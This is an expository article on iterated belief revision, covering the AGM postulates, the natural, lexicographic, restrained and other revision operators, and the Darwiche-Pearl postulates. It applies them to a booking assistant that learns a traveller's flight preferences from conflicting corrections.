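# Iterated belief revision for learning preferences from sequential corrections

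## What is being revised when an agent is corrected?

Belief revision is a field of logic, philosophy and artificial intelligence that studies how an agent should change its beliefs when new information conflicts with them. Iterated belief revision studies long sequences of such changes, each starting from the result of the previous one. Logicians built the theory mainly for beliefs about facts, but it can also describe an agent that learns what a person wants from a series of corrections. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, lists user feedback, corrections and changing preferences among the inputs that require AI systems to revise their beliefs.

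A traveller is using a booking assistant to choose among the four flights on a route. She rejects the first proposal as too expensive and asks the assistant to stay within budget. The next proposal has a long stopover, so she asks for a direct flight. The assistant then proposes the only flight that is both within budget and direct. She turns it down because it leaves at 4 a.m., and asks for "anything but the cheap direct one".

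Let b stand for "within budget" and d for "direct". A bar over a letter means the flight lacks that attribute. Her corrections are b, then d, then ¬(b∧d), where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

| Flight | b | d | ¬(b∧d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bd: within budget, direct | yes | yes | no |
| bd̄: within budget, with a stop | yes | no | yes |
| b̄d: over budget, direct | no | yes | yes |
| b̄d̄: over budget, with a stop | no | no | yes |

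Each correction is reasonable, and any two can be satisfied by the same flight, but no flight satisfies all three. The assistant cannot simply filter the list, so it needs a rule for choosing what to give up.

### Options, formulas and orderings

Each flight is an option to rank, and its attributes describe it completely. In belief revision, an option corresponds to a possible world, which assigns "true" or "false" to every basic statement. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) uses the standard language for such worlds, which has finitely many basic statements and the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if". Each expression in this language, called a formula, picks out the set of options that satisfy it, so d picks out bd and b̄d. A set of formulas is consistent if at least one option satisfies them all.

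An ordering (in the technical vocabulary, a total preorder) ranks all the options and allows ties. The relation "at least as good as" must be reflexive, meaning that every option is at least as good as itself. It must be transitive: if u is at least as good as v, and v as w, then u is at least as good as w. And it must be total, so that the agent can compare any two options. A relation with these properties always sorts the options into classes, which one can list from best to worst:

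bd > {bd̄, b̄d} > b̄d̄

Braces enclose ties. Four options admit 75 different orderings, 24 of them without any tie.

A reward model is a trained function that gives each option a number meant to reflect how much people prefer it. Sorting the options by these numbers produces an ordering, but different sets of numbers can produce the same one. For example, scores of 9, 4, 4 and 1 for the flights, in the order of the table, give the ordering above, and so do scores of 5, 4, 4 and −20. An ordering shows that one option is better than another but not by how much, so it leaves out the gaps between scores.

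### A single revision

The standard account of a single revision is the AGM model, which dates from 1985 and is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the details. The agent's state is a belief set, a set of formulas that contains all its logical consequences. Expansion adds a formula and removes nothing. Contraction removes a formula. Revision adds a formula and removes whatever would contradict it. To revise by c, the agent can contract by ¬c and then expand by c.

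A belief set corresponds to a set of options, namely those that satisfy every formula in it. For an agent that has to choose, these are the options it currently regards as best, and it accepts a formula when all of them satisfy it. The eight AGM postulates then become conditions on how the set of best options may change. Closure, the requirement that the result be a belief set at all, holds automatically in this form. The others come to the following, for a correction c:

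- Success: every new best option satisfies c.
- Inclusion and vacuity: if some of the old best options already satisfy c, the new best options are exactly those.
- Consistency: if any option at all satisfies c, there is at least one new best option.
- Extensionality: wording makes no difference, so ¬(b∧d) has the same effect as "over budget or not direct".
- Superexpansion and subexpansion: if some of the new best options also satisfy a further formula e, then revising by c∧e in one go would have yielded exactly those.

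Suppose the assistant starts with all four flights tied. After b, the best flights are bd and bd̄. Only bd also satisfies d, so after d it is the single best flight. The postulates fix both of these steps, but they fix very little of the third. The third correction excludes bd, so the new best flights must come from bd̄, b̄d and b̄d̄, and any of the seven non-empty subsets of these three is compatible with all eight postulates. One of these subsets contains only b̄d̄, the expensive flight with a stopover, which goes against both of the traveller's earlier requests.

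This result is odd for a theory guided by what Aravanis calls minimal change, the idea that an agent should modify its beliefs as little as possible in response to the input. The eight postulates capture only part of that idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme operation that satisfies all eight. If the input contradicts any old belief, the operation discards every old belief and keeps only the input and its consequences. Applied to the traveller's third correction, it leaves the three remaining flights tied for best, as if she had never mentioned budget or stopovers.

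Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon found what all the permissible rules have in common. By their theorem, a revision rule satisfies the eight postulates if and only if there is, for every belief set K, an ordering of the options with two properties. Its top class consists of exactly the options that satisfy K (if there are any), and revising K by any c yields the best options in that ordering among those that satisfy c. In symbols,

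[K∗c] = best([c], ≤_K)

where [c] is the set of options that satisfy c, K∗c is the revised belief set and ≤_K is the ordering that belongs to K. Papers on belief revision usually write "min" where this formula has "best", because by convention the most plausible worlds have the lowest rank. Adam Grove's earlier version of the idea surrounds the current best options with concentric spheres, and the agent moves outward until it meets the first sphere that contains an option satisfying c.

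In the example, only bd satisfies the agent's belief set after two corrections. If the agent's ordering is bd > bd̄ > b̄d > b̄d̄, the third correction leads to bd̄, the cheap flight with a stop. If it is bd > b̄d > bd̄ > b̄d̄, the same correction leads to b̄d, the expensive direct flight. Both agents are rational by the AGM standard, and they differ only in their orderings, which nothing before the third correction revealed.

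Katsuno and Mendelzon proved their result for propositional logic with finitely many basic statements, which covers the flights example. Sauerwald (2021) generalised the approach to every logic with a classical model-theoretic semantics. AGM theory requires preference structures such as this ordering but offers limited guidance on how to acquire them from users, data or experts, which Almeida and Casals count among the gaps between theory and practice.

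### Why the next correction needs an ordering

The theorem attaches an ordering to each belief set separately, and nothing connects the ordering for one belief set with the ordering for another. Friedman and Halpern (1996), in *Belief Revision*, a critique of the field's methods, concluded that a revision takes an ordering and a formula and returns a belief set, but no new ordering for the next revision to use. Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki, in *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision*, likewise describe the original AGM paradigm as limited to one step.

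An agent could still continue by looking up, at each step, the ordering stored for its current belief set, but it would lose the history of how it reached that set. A traveller who asks for b and then d, one who asks for d and then b, and one who asks for both in a single message all bring the assistant to the same belief set. If revision is a fixed function of belief set and input, the assistant must then respond to ¬(b∧d) in the same way for all three. It cannot drop the budget preference for one traveller and the directness preference for another, even if the order of their requests was good evidence of what each cared about more.

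Friedman and Halpern discuss a case with this structure. An agent believes p and q, then learns that at least one of them is false. It should keep the one it believes more strongly and drop the other. But its belief set is the same whichever belief is stronger, because a propositional language has no formula for comparing the strength of beliefs. Friedman and Halpern conclude that it is unreasonable to treat revision as a function of the belief set when the language cannot express such differences in strength.

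One solution is for the agent to revise the ordering itself. A revision operator then takes an ordering and a correction and returns a new ordering, to which the next correction can be applied. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* likewise treats an epistemic state that encodes preferences as the object of revision, which makes iteration possible. The Katsuno–Mendelzon condition still determines the top class of the new ordering but leaves everything below it open. If the traveller's third correction makes bd̄ the single best flight, there are 13 ways to order the other three flights beneath it. The operators in the literature, including lexicographic, natural and restrained revision, are different policies for choosing among these orderings. Further postulates, of which Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl's are the best known, restrict the policies.

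Orderings are not strictly necessary for iteration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a small change to the AGM construction allows a single selection function, which picks the beliefs most worth keeping, to work for all belief sets. Repeated revision is then well defined, but it is guaranteed to satisfy only the usual AGM postulates, which give no guidance on how one revision should affect the next. Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* takes the most general view and defines a revision strategy over whole sequences of inputs, so that an agent's beliefs may depend on its entire history. An ordering summarizes that history, and an agent that stores only the ordering assumes it will need nothing the summary leaves out.

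Lin also presents a case, adapted from Robert Stalnaker, in which even a careful step-by-step reviser seems to go wrong. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, so she gives up her beliefs about the nationality of both but keeps her belief about Satie. She then learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is compatible with her current beliefs, so by vacuity she should still believe that Satie is French and conclude that all three are. Yet it seems sensible for her to weigh both reports together against her original beliefs and become unsure about Satie as well. Lin leaves room for defenders of the postulate to explain the case away. For an agent under correction, the difficulty arises as early as the second step. When the traveller asks for a direct flight, the assistant must keep insisting on budget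 because the two requests are compatible, whereas a human travel agent might wonder whether she had just decided to spend more.

### Three ways to read a correction

So far we have used the reordering reading, in which a correction is a formula that good options should satisfy. The agent stores one ordering of the options, and the correction changes it into another. Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu's logic of preference upgrade works in this way. As Lang and van der Torre summarise it in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, a command from an authority to see to it that c makes the agent prefer options that satisfy c to options that do not, and a suggestion is a milder upgrade. The ordering does not represent any hidden fact. The traveller's words change what the assistant prefers because she is entitled to give instructions.

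Much feedback does not come as a formula, however, as when a person picks one of two flights. On the comparison reading, the agent stores a set of comparisons between options, and a correction adds another. If the new comparison and the old ones no longer fit into a single ordering, the agent must drop some of the old ones. Sven Ove Hansson developed a theory of this kind, in which the agent revises its preferences in response to sentences such as "p is at least as good as q". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the AGM model seems to need some modification for this purpose. *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, by Haret and Wallner, studies a closely related problem, in which the agent adjusts a prior preference to input from an authoritative source while preserving properties such as transitivity and giving up no more information than it must.

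Like the reordering reading, the comparison reading needs an ordering to guide revision, but that ordering ranks comparisons instead of options. In *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021), each prior preference comes with a total preorder over its own direct comparisons, which the agent uses to decide which of them to keep alongside the new input. If two old comparisons tie and the agent cannot keep both, it keeps neither. A strict order over the comparisons avoids this by ruling out ties.

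The third possibility is that the traveller had a settled ordering of flights all along, and that her corrections are evidence about it. On this evidence reading, her preferences stay fixed and the agent's beliefs about them change. A "world" is now a complete ordering of the options, and four flights have 75 such orderings. The agent needs a measure of plausibility or probability over all of them, and an assumption about how a person with a given ordering will speak. A reward model fits this reading when its developers treat the scores as estimates of what people already prefer.

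How the assistant should score the 75 candidate orderings depends on what "b" means as a claim about an ordering. Lang and van der Torre list three ways to derive a preference for a formula from an ordering of options. On the strong version, every option that satisfies the formula beats every option that does not. On the optimistic version, the best option that satisfies it beats the best that does not, and on the pessimistic version, the worst option that satisfies it beats the worst that does not. On all three versions, none of the 75 orderings makes all three of the traveller's corrections true. On the optimistic version, b and d together put bd alone at the top, but ¬(b∧d) requires another option to beat it. On the pessimistic version, b and d together put b̄d̄ alone at the bottom, but ¬(b∧d) puts bd alone there. The strong version implies the other two, so the corrections conflict on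 it as well.

The evidence reading therefore cannot treat corrections as certain. Friedman and Halpern distinguish two scenarios that papers on belief revision often conflate. In the first, the agent has reliable sensors and knows what it observes, so no observation can contradict an earlier one and a sequence like the traveller's could never occur. In the second, each observation has some strength and is weighed against what the agent already believes, so the agent may end up not believing the latest one. They had no specific proposal for how to do this weighing. Delgrande (2025) offers one probabilistic framework, in which the agent can believe a formula whose probability is below 1. The framework is connected to iterated revision through Jeffrey conditionalisation, a rule for updating on uncertain evidence. Its worlds are ordinary possible worlds, and applying it to the traveller would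 require replacing them with whole orderings.

The right reading depends on who is speaking and why. An assistant that hears ¬(b∧d) has only received its latest instruction under the reordering reading, whereas under the evidence reading it has learned that at least one of three messages was mistaken, badly worded, or about something its vocabulary does not cover.

### From plausibility to preference

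The theorems of belief revision concern a finite set, an ordering on it and some subsets. The proofs hold whether "above" in the ordering means "more plausible" or "better". Lang and van der Torre note that Michael Freund's results on revising rankings hold under either interpretation. The field's history also makes it more natural to apply the theorems to preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the AGM model came partly from attempts to formalise changes in norms, and Alchourrón and Makinson had worked on changes in legal codes before they turned to beliefs.

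The parts of belief revision change meaning when they are applied to preferences. The worlds at the top of a plausibility ordering are those the agent takes to be possibly actual. Exactly one world is actual, and if it lies near the bottom, the agent was wrong. The options at the top of a preference ordering are those the agent would choose, and only the traveller, not any observation of flights, can show that choice to be mistaken. Success means trusting a report when the agent revises beliefs, but obeying a request when it revises preferences. There may be reason to obey even when the request is a poor guide to what the person wants. Minimal change, which keeps the agent from discarding information when it revises beliefs, becomes a kind of loyalty to earlier instructions.

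In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff compares Hansson's AGM-style model with Richard Bradley's Bayesian one. In both models, preferences change because the agent must restore consistency after some of them have shifted. Grüne-Yanoff objects that the Bayesian model is unrealistic, neglects an important mechanism of change and ignores relevant information the agent already has, such as which options are similar. These objections are reasons besides convenience to use a qualitative ordering instead of probabilities and utilities.

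Lang and van der Torre give a reason for caution about using one ordering for both preference and plausibility. Someone wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants to. Her preferences rank four possible states, depending on whether she eats and whether the fish is fresh. Eating fresh sushi is best, eating old sushi is worst, and the two states in which she doesn't eat tie in between. Learning that the fish is old doesn't change this ranking, but it makes the states with old fish more plausible than the states with fresh fish. She no longer wants to eat because she compares the most plausible state in which she eats with the most plausible state in which she doesn't.

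They add that whether her preferences "really" changed is partly a question of language. They changed if the vocabulary includes only eating, but not if it also includes freshness. The booking assistant's vocabulary is similarly limited. It has only b and d, so it cannot express the traveller's objection to a departure at four in the morning. If departure time were a third attribute, the traveller's ordering could have been stable throughout, with a cheap direct flight at a reasonable hour at the top. An assistant that records her complaint as ¬(b∧d) will disfavour cheap direct flights in general, including one that leaves at noon.

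## How do the main operators reorder the options?

After a correction, every operator that satisfies the AGM postulates ranks the same options first. These are the options that ranked highest before the correction among those that satisfy it. The operators differ in how they order the rest, and therefore in how the agent will respond to the next correction.

The main operators are simplest to define if we write an ordering as a list of classes, C₀ > C₁ > … > Cₘ, with the best options in C₀, and specify how a correction c changes the list. Liberatore (2021) defines ten operators this way in *On Mixed Iterated Revisions*. They all work by moving options up the list, splitting classes or merging classes.

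Let [c] again be the set of options that satisfy c. Then C∩[c] contains the options in a class C that satisfy c, and C∖[c] contains the rest of C. Let Cᵢ be the first class with an option that satisfies c, so Cᵢ∩[c] is the set of best options that satisfy c. Empty classes in a formula drop out of the list.

### Moving options up

Lexicographic revision moves every option that satisfies the correction above every option that does not. Within each of the two groups the old order stays as it was:

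C₀∩[c] > … > Cₘ∩[c] > C₀∖[c] > … > Cₘ∖[c]

A stream of lexicographic revisions orders options the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then by the second when the first letters match. The latest correction makes the main division, and, as Liberatore (2025) explains in *Representing states in iterated belief revision*, earlier corrections only break ties.

Natural revision takes only the best options that satisfy the correction, moves them to the top and leaves everything else alone:

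Cᵢ∩[c] > C₀ > … > Cᵢ₋₁ > Cᵢ∖[c] > Cᵢ₊₁ > … > Cₘ

The difference between lexicographic and natural revision can be large. Suppose an assistant ranks the flights bd > bd̄ > b̄d > b̄d̄, and the traveller asks for anything but bd, the cheap direct flight. Lexicographic revision moves bd from first place to last, while natural revision only swaps it with bd̄. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011; first appeared in 2006) places the two operators at opposite ends of the range that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates allow, with natural revision changing the ordering least and lexicographic revision changing it most.

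Lexicographic and natural revision both go back to Wolfgang Spohn, who considered and rejected them in 1988. Abhaya Nayak took up lexicographic revision in the early 1990s, and Craig Boutilier independently reintroduced natural revision at about the same time.

### Splitting ties

Refinement uses the correction only to break existing ties. It splits each class into the options that satisfy c and those that do not, and it never lifts an option past one that was strictly better:

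C₀∩[c] > C₀∖[c] > … > Cₘ∩[c] > Cₘ∖[c]

Odile Papini studied this operation in 2001, and Booth and Meyer call it "backwards revision". It is not strictly a revision, because it does not guarantee success. If none of the current best options satisfies the correction, they remain the best options.

Restrained revision adds the missing guarantee. It breaks ties as refinement does, and it also moves the best options that satisfy the correction to the top:

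Cᵢ∩[c] > C₀ > … > Cᵢ₋₁ > Cᵢ∖[c] > Cᵢ₊₁∩[c] > Cᵢ₊₁∖[c] > … > Cₘ∩[c] > Cₘ∖[c]

The classes above Cᵢ are not split because they contain no option that satisfies c. Booth and Meyer introduced the operator as a replacement for natural revision, and it is nearly as conservative. The two give different orderings only if some class below Cᵢ mixes options that satisfy c with options that do not. In Booth and Meyer's pairwise definition, if options v and w are both outside the new top class, then v is at least as good as w after the revision if and only if v was strictly better before, or the two were tied and either v satisfies c or w does not.

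Booth and Chandler (2018), in *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, generalise the recipe. They start from a family of operators that may fail to put the correction on top, then apply natural revision to restore success, which they call "naturalisation". Naturalising refinement yields restrained revision, and the resulting family also includes lexicographic revision.

### Merging classes

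Very radical revision, due to Hans Rott, treats the options that satisfy the correction exactly as lexicographic revision does, but puts all the others into a single class at the bottom:

C₀∩[c] > … > Cₘ∩[c] > all other options

Very radical revision is a milder version of irrevocable revision, which permanently removes the options that violate the correction. An assistant could never again offer a flight over budget after an irrevocable revision by b. It still could after a very radical revision, but it would no longer have any reason to offer one over-budget flight before another.

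Full meet revision goes further and keeps only the top class separate:

Cᵢ∩[c] > all other options

Full meet revision began as a method for revising beliefs once. It combines every way of minimally changing the old beliefs, assuming that nothing favours one way over another. An agent that starts from a flat ordering and always uses full meet revision behaves like the extreme operation described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, which discards all old beliefs when an input contradicts any of them.

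Merging loses information, which is sometimes appropriate. Liberatore imagines that a truck full of parrots crashes nearby and frees thousands of exotic birds. A red bird, previously a far-fetched explanation for a sighting, is now as likely as a local animal, so the agent should rank the two together. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, calls revisions that erase beliefs about unrelated matters "epiphanic". One of his examples is the discovery that a man is a pathological liar, which casts doubt on the agent's beliefs about where he comes from. A booking assistant would be in a similar position if it learned that the earlier requests came from a different passenger.

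The same paper also classifies operators by scope. A "contingent" revision applies new information only to the situations the agent currently finds most credible or, for preferences, only to the best options that satisfy the correction. Natural and full meet revision are contingent, while lexicographic and very radical revision apply the correction across the whole ordering. Restrained revision is in between because it applies the correction fully at the top of the ordering and uses it only to break ties elsewhere.

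### The flights under six operators

The traveller's corrections were b, then d, then ¬(b∧d). With all four flights tied at the start, the operators give the following results.

| Operator | After b | After d | After ¬(b∧d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | {bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄} | bd > b̄d > bd̄ > b̄d̄ | b̄d > bd̄ > b̄d̄ > bd |
| Natural | {bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄} | bd > bd̄ > {b̄d, b̄d̄} | bd̄ > bd > {b̄d, b̄d̄} |
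| Restrained | {bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄} | bd > bd̄ > b̄d > b̄d̄ | bd̄ > bd > b̄d > b̄d̄ |
| Refinement | {bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄} | bd > bd̄ > b̄d > b̄d̄ | bd > bd̄ > b̄d > b̄d̄ |
| Very radical | {bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄} | bd > b̄d > {bd̄, b̄d̄} | b̄d > {bd̄, b̄d̄} > bd |
| Full meet | {bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄} | bd > {bd̄, b̄d, b̄d̄} | {bd̄, b̄d, b̄d̄} > bd |

After b, all six orderings are the same, because a flat ordering has a single class, which b can divide in only one way. After d, the orderings differ, but the traveller couldn't notice, because every version of the assistant now proposes the cheap direct flight. The difference is in what comes second: an expensive direct flight, a cheap one with a stop, or a tie.

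After her third correction, the operators favour different flights. Lexicographic and very radical revision rank the expensive direct flight first, which satisfies her two latest corrections but not the budget. Natural and restrained revision rank the cheap flight with a stop first, which satisfies the first and third corrections. Refinement still ranks bd first, the flight she has just turned down, because no ties remain for it to break. Full meet revision leaves the other three flights tied, including the expensive one with a stop.

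Lexicographic revision ranks the cheap direct flight below an expensive flight with a stop, even though the traveller complained only about a 4 a.m. departure. Restrained revision keeps the cheap direct flight in second place. This reflects her preferences much better if she objected only to that departure, but the lexicographic ordering is more accurate if she meant to exclude all cheap direct flights, perhaps because a budget airline once stranded her.

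Natural and restrained revision agree on the best flight at every step so far, but a fourth correction can make them disagree. If the cheap fares sell out and the traveller tells the assistant to look above her budget, the next correction is ¬b. Natural revision then produces {b̄d, b̄d̄} > bd̄ > bd, which leaves the assistant indifferent between a direct flight and one with a stop. Restrained revision produces b̄d > bd̄ > bd > b̄d̄, which ranks the direct flight first. It had kept her request for a direct flight as a tie-breaker among the expensive flights, where natural revision never recorded it.

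### Why natural revision drops the request for a direct flight

Oddly, natural revision keeps the traveller's oldest request and drops a more recent one that she never withdrew. This happens because, when she asks for a direct flight in the second step, natural revision lifts only the best one, bd. The other direct flight, b̄d, stays at the bottom, where her first request put it. When she then rules out bd, she removes the only flight that her request for a direct flight had moved up.

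A theorem of Liberatore's makes this precise. Natural revision by c produces the same ordering as lexicographic revision by a stronger formula, which holds for the best options satisfying c and for no others. These options all belong to a single class, so lifting them above everything else is just what natural revision does. On the flight example, natural revision by b, d and ¬(b∧d) therefore amounts to lexicographic revision by

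b, then b∧d, then b∧¬d.

The traveller asked for a direct flight, but the assistant recorded a request for a direct flight within budget. Then it recorded "anything but the cheap direct one" as a request for a cheap flight with a stop. Her budget appears in all three formulas, but her wish for a direct flight appears only in the second, and the third contradicts it. *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (2023) describes the general mechanism, in which natural revision adds the current situation as a condition on whatever the agent learns. The agent therefore cannot accept any correction unconditionally except the first, when the ordering is still flat and imposes no conditions.

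Booth and Meyer state the consequence as a rule that characterises natural revision. If all the best options after one correction violate the next correction, the best options after both are the same as if the first had never been made. In the example, the best option, bd, violates ¬(b∧d), so the assistant chooses the same flight as if the traveller had never asked for a direct one. If she had asked for a direct flight first and mentioned her budget second, the assistant would have ignored her budget instead and chosen the expensive direct flight.

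None of this means that older requests count for more as a rule. In Darwiche and Pearl's example against natural revision, we see an animal that appears to be a bird. As it comes closer we see that it is red, and then an expert tells us it is not a bird. Under natural revision we give up the oldest belief, that it is a bird, because the expert contradicts it. We also stop believing that it is red, even though nobody has questioned its colour, because natural revision recorded the colour only for the case where the animal is a bird.

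Restrained revision handles the red animal example well. Learning that the animal is red breaks the tie among non-birds as well as among birds, so when the expert says it is not a bird, the best remaining possibility is a red non-bird. In the flight example, however, restrained revision drops the wish for a direct flight, just as natural revision does. The request for a direct flight breaks the tie between the two expensive flights, but it does not move the expensive direct flight above the cheap one with a stop, which already ranked higher.

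The two examples differ in whether their corrections *counteract* each other, a term from Booth and Meyer. Two corrections counteract each other, relative to an ordering, if the best options that satisfy one all violate the other, and vice versa. Relative to the ordering after b, d and ¬(b∧d) counteract each other, because the best option for d is bd, which violates ¬(b∧d), and the best option for ¬(b∧d) is bd̄, which violates d. When two successive corrections counteract each other, restrained revision always gives up the earlier one and uses the older ordering to pick the best options that satisfy the later one. "Red" and "not a bird" do not counteract each other, because some of the best non-birds are red.

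Whether the older ordering should have this much influence depends on the case. Booth and Meyer give an example in its favour. In a wildlife park, we see that a distant creature is red. Someone who knows the area tells us that if it is red, it is a bird. It comes closer and turns out not to be a bird. As with the traveller's corrections, any two of these inputs can be true together, but not all three. Lexicographic revision keeps the last two and concludes that the creature is not red, contrary to what we saw. Restrained revision keeps the observation that it is red and drops the rule we were told.

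An example from Darwiche and Pearl favors lexicographic revision instead. We believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then get persuasive evidence that John did it, and then persuasive evidence that Mary did. Restrained revision concludes that Mary acted alone. Lexicographic revision concludes that both were involved, which Darwiche and Pearl thought was sensible. The verdict in each example is plausible, but only because we assume that the first sighting in the park was firm and that the initial belief in a lone murderer was not, and the formulas don't include this information.

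### Rewriting one operator as another

Liberatore proved several more results that express one operator through others. One is that restrained revision by c gives the same ordering as refinement by c followed by natural revision by c. At the second step of the flight example, refinement turns {bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄} into bd > bd̄ > b̄d > b̄d̄, and natural revision then changes nothing. At the third step there are no ties for refinement to break, so only natural revision changes the ordering, by moving bd̄ to the top.

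If the initial ordering is flat, refining by a correction has the same effect as applying that correction by lexicographic revision at the start of the stream. A lexicographic revision and a refinement that directly follows it can swap places without changing the result. In either order, the agent compares two options first by the lexicographic correction, then by the old ordering, and last by the refinement. A refinement can therefore move back past each earlier lexicographic revision until it reaches the start of the stream, where it acts on the flat ordering exactly as a lexicographic revision would.

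A stream of refinements is accordingly a stream of lexicographic revisions in reverse. Refinement by b, d and ¬(b∧d) should match lexicographic revision by ¬(b∧d), then d, then b, and it does:

{bd̄, b̄d, b̄d̄} > bd

b̄d > bd > {bd̄, b̄d̄}

bd > bd̄ > b̄d > b̄d̄

The operators that merge classes need one more ingredient, which Liberatore calls severe antiwithdrawal. It merges all classes from the top of the list down to the first one that contains an option satisfying c. Very radical revision by c is then lexicographic revision by ¬c, severe antiwithdrawal for c, and lexicographic revision by c. For the traveller's second correction, d, the three steps give

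bd̄ > b̄d̄ > bd > b̄d

{bd̄, b̄d̄, bd} > b̄d

bd > b̄d > {bd̄, b̄d̄}

The first step moves the flights with a stop to the top, the second ranks them equally, and the third returns the direct flights to their place.

Four flights are easy to list, but twenty yes-or-no attributes describe more than a million options, and each further attribute doubles the number. An agent can instead store the corrections and work out the best options when it needs them. Liberatore compared four ways to store an ordering and found that a history of lexicographic revisions takes the least space, and that some short histories become exponentially longer when written out class by class. For a mixed stream, he gives an algorithm that needs only a polynomial number of calls to a program that checks formulas for consistency. On a purely lexicographic stream, the algorithm chooses a maximal consistent subset of the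 corrections by starting from the latest and working backwards, adding each earlier correction that is consistent with those already chosen.

### Mixing operators in one stream

Since all these operators take an ordering and return an ordering, an agent can use a different one for each correction. Liberatore argues that it should, and his main argument is a story with the same inputs as the red bird example: "bird", "red" and "not a bird". A peasant tells a hunter that there is a strange bird in a thicket. On his way there, the hunter meets the postman, who mentions that he saw something red in it. The hunter throws stones into the thicket, nothing flies out, and he concludes that the two men have played a joke on him. This time the hunter is right to stop believing that there is something red in the thicket, which is the result natural revision gives.

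A policeman then tells the hunter that if the animal is red, he may not hunt it. This is a general rule from a reliable source, and it holds whether or not there is a bird in the thicket, so lexicographic revision is appropriate. Finally, the hunter hears a sound of feathers. There may be a bird after all, and if there is, the postman may have been telling the truth about its colour. An agent that had deleted the first two reports could not reconsider the postman's claim. With natural revision for the reports and lexicographic revision for the rule, the best remaining possibility is a red bird that the hunter may not hunt.

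The traveller's corrections also differ in scope. Her request for a direct flight sounds like a general rule, which calls for lexicographic revision. Her rejection of the 4 a.m. departure concerns one proposal, which calls for natural revision. This mixture gives

b̄d > bd > bd̄ > b̄d̄

The assistant proposes the expensive direct flight, as it would if it used lexicographic revision for every correction, but the cheap direct flight now ranks second instead of last. The flight it proposes after the third correction depends entirely on the operator it used for the second. The operator for the third correction affects only the ranking below that flight, provided it guarantees success.

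Liberatore treats the choice of operator as a separate problem but suggests three ways to make it. An agent could choose by the source's reliability, using lexicographic revision for trustworthy sources, natural revision for plausible but less reliable ones, and refinement for the rest. It could instead choose by scope, reserving lexicographic revision for sources whose information has held up through later changes. Or it could treat every input as a natural revision at first and promote it to a lexicographic one if it proves to be general. For an assistant with a single user, scope is a more useful guide than reliability, but the assistant has to learn it from something other than the formula, such as the wording of the request or a follow-up question.

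A wrong guess about scope may not become apparent until a later correction. Suppose the traveller sees the price of the expensive direct flight and repeats that she wants to stay within budget. The assistant that used the mixture goes back to the cheap direct flight, whereas one that used lexicographic revision throughout offers the cheap flight with a stop. The first assistant has found what she wanted if there is another cheap direct flight at noon, but if the 4 a.m. departure is the only cheap direct flight, it has proposed the one she already turned down.

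## What rules should repeated revision obey?

The AGM postulates determine only the top of the new ordering, so they permit strange results below it. After the traveller asks for a flight within budget and then for a direct one, an AGM operator could rank the expensive flight with a stop second, although it meets neither request.

Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that the AGM postulates are too weak for sequences of inputs because they do not protect conditional beliefs. A conditional belief is something an agent would accept if it learned something else. For a booking assistant, conditional beliefs are fallback plans, such as "if she has to go over budget, offer her a direct flight". Darwiche and Pearl proposed four more postulates to protect these beliefs.

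### Four conditions on successive corrections

Each postulate has two forms. One concerns a correction c and the correction e that follows it, and the other concerns how revision by c may change the ordering. In the table, an agent rejects a formula when none of its best options satisfy it.

| Postulate | For corrections c, then e | For the ordering, on revision by c |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If e entails c, the best options are the same as after e alone. | Two options that both satisfy c keep their order. |
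| DP2 | If e contradicts c, the best options are the same as after e alone. | Two options that both violate c keep their order. |
| DP3 | If the agent would accept c after e alone, it accepts c after c and e. | An option that satisfies c and was strictly better than one that violates c stays strictly better. |
| DP4 | If the agent would not reject c after e alone, it does not reject c after c and e. | An option that satisfies c and was at least as good as one that violates c stays at least as good. |

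Under DP1, a more specific request makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant, as when the traveller asks for a direct flight and then for a direct flight within budget. Under DP2, the later of two contradictory requests prevails as if the earlier one had never been made. DP3 and DP4 ensure that asking for something never counts against it. If a request to stay within budget would by itself leave direct flights as an option, they must remain an option when the traveller has first asked for a direct flight.

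Darwiche and Pearl proved that the two forms are equivalent, given the AGM postulates. One direction of the proof uses a formula e that exactly two options satisfy. For DP2, if options v and w both violate c, then a formula that only they satisfy contradicts c. DP2 then requires the agent to choose between v and w in the same way whether or not it has first revised by c, so revision by c cannot have changed their order. Conversely, any e that contradicts c selects only from options that violate c. If revision by c leaves the order of those options unchanged, the same ones still rank best.

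Under the ordering forms, the order within each group stays fixed, and no option that satisfies c may fall relative to one that violates it. An operator can therefore choose only how far to raise the satisfying options relative to the violating ones, and success already requires the best satisfying options to be at the top.

### Independence and recalcitrance

DP3 and DP4 allow a correction to leave a tie unbroken. If a direct flight and a flight with a stop are tied, the traveller can ask for a direct flight and the two may stay tied. Independence, a postulate that Jin and Thielscher named and that Booth and Meyer proposed separately, rules this out:

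- For successive corrections: if the agent would not reject c after e alone, it accepts c after c and e.
- For the ordering: an option that satisfies c and was at least as good as one that violates c becomes strictly better.

Independence implies both DP3 and DP4. Booth and Meyer call an operator admissible if it satisfies the AGM postulates, DP1, DP2, Independence and a stricter version of extensionality, which requires equivalent corrections to produce the same ordering of options. The stricter version is necessary because Darwiche and Pearl required only the same best options. An assistant could respond to "direct" and to "not with a stop" by proposing the same flight but storing different orderings, and the difference would emerge at the next correction.

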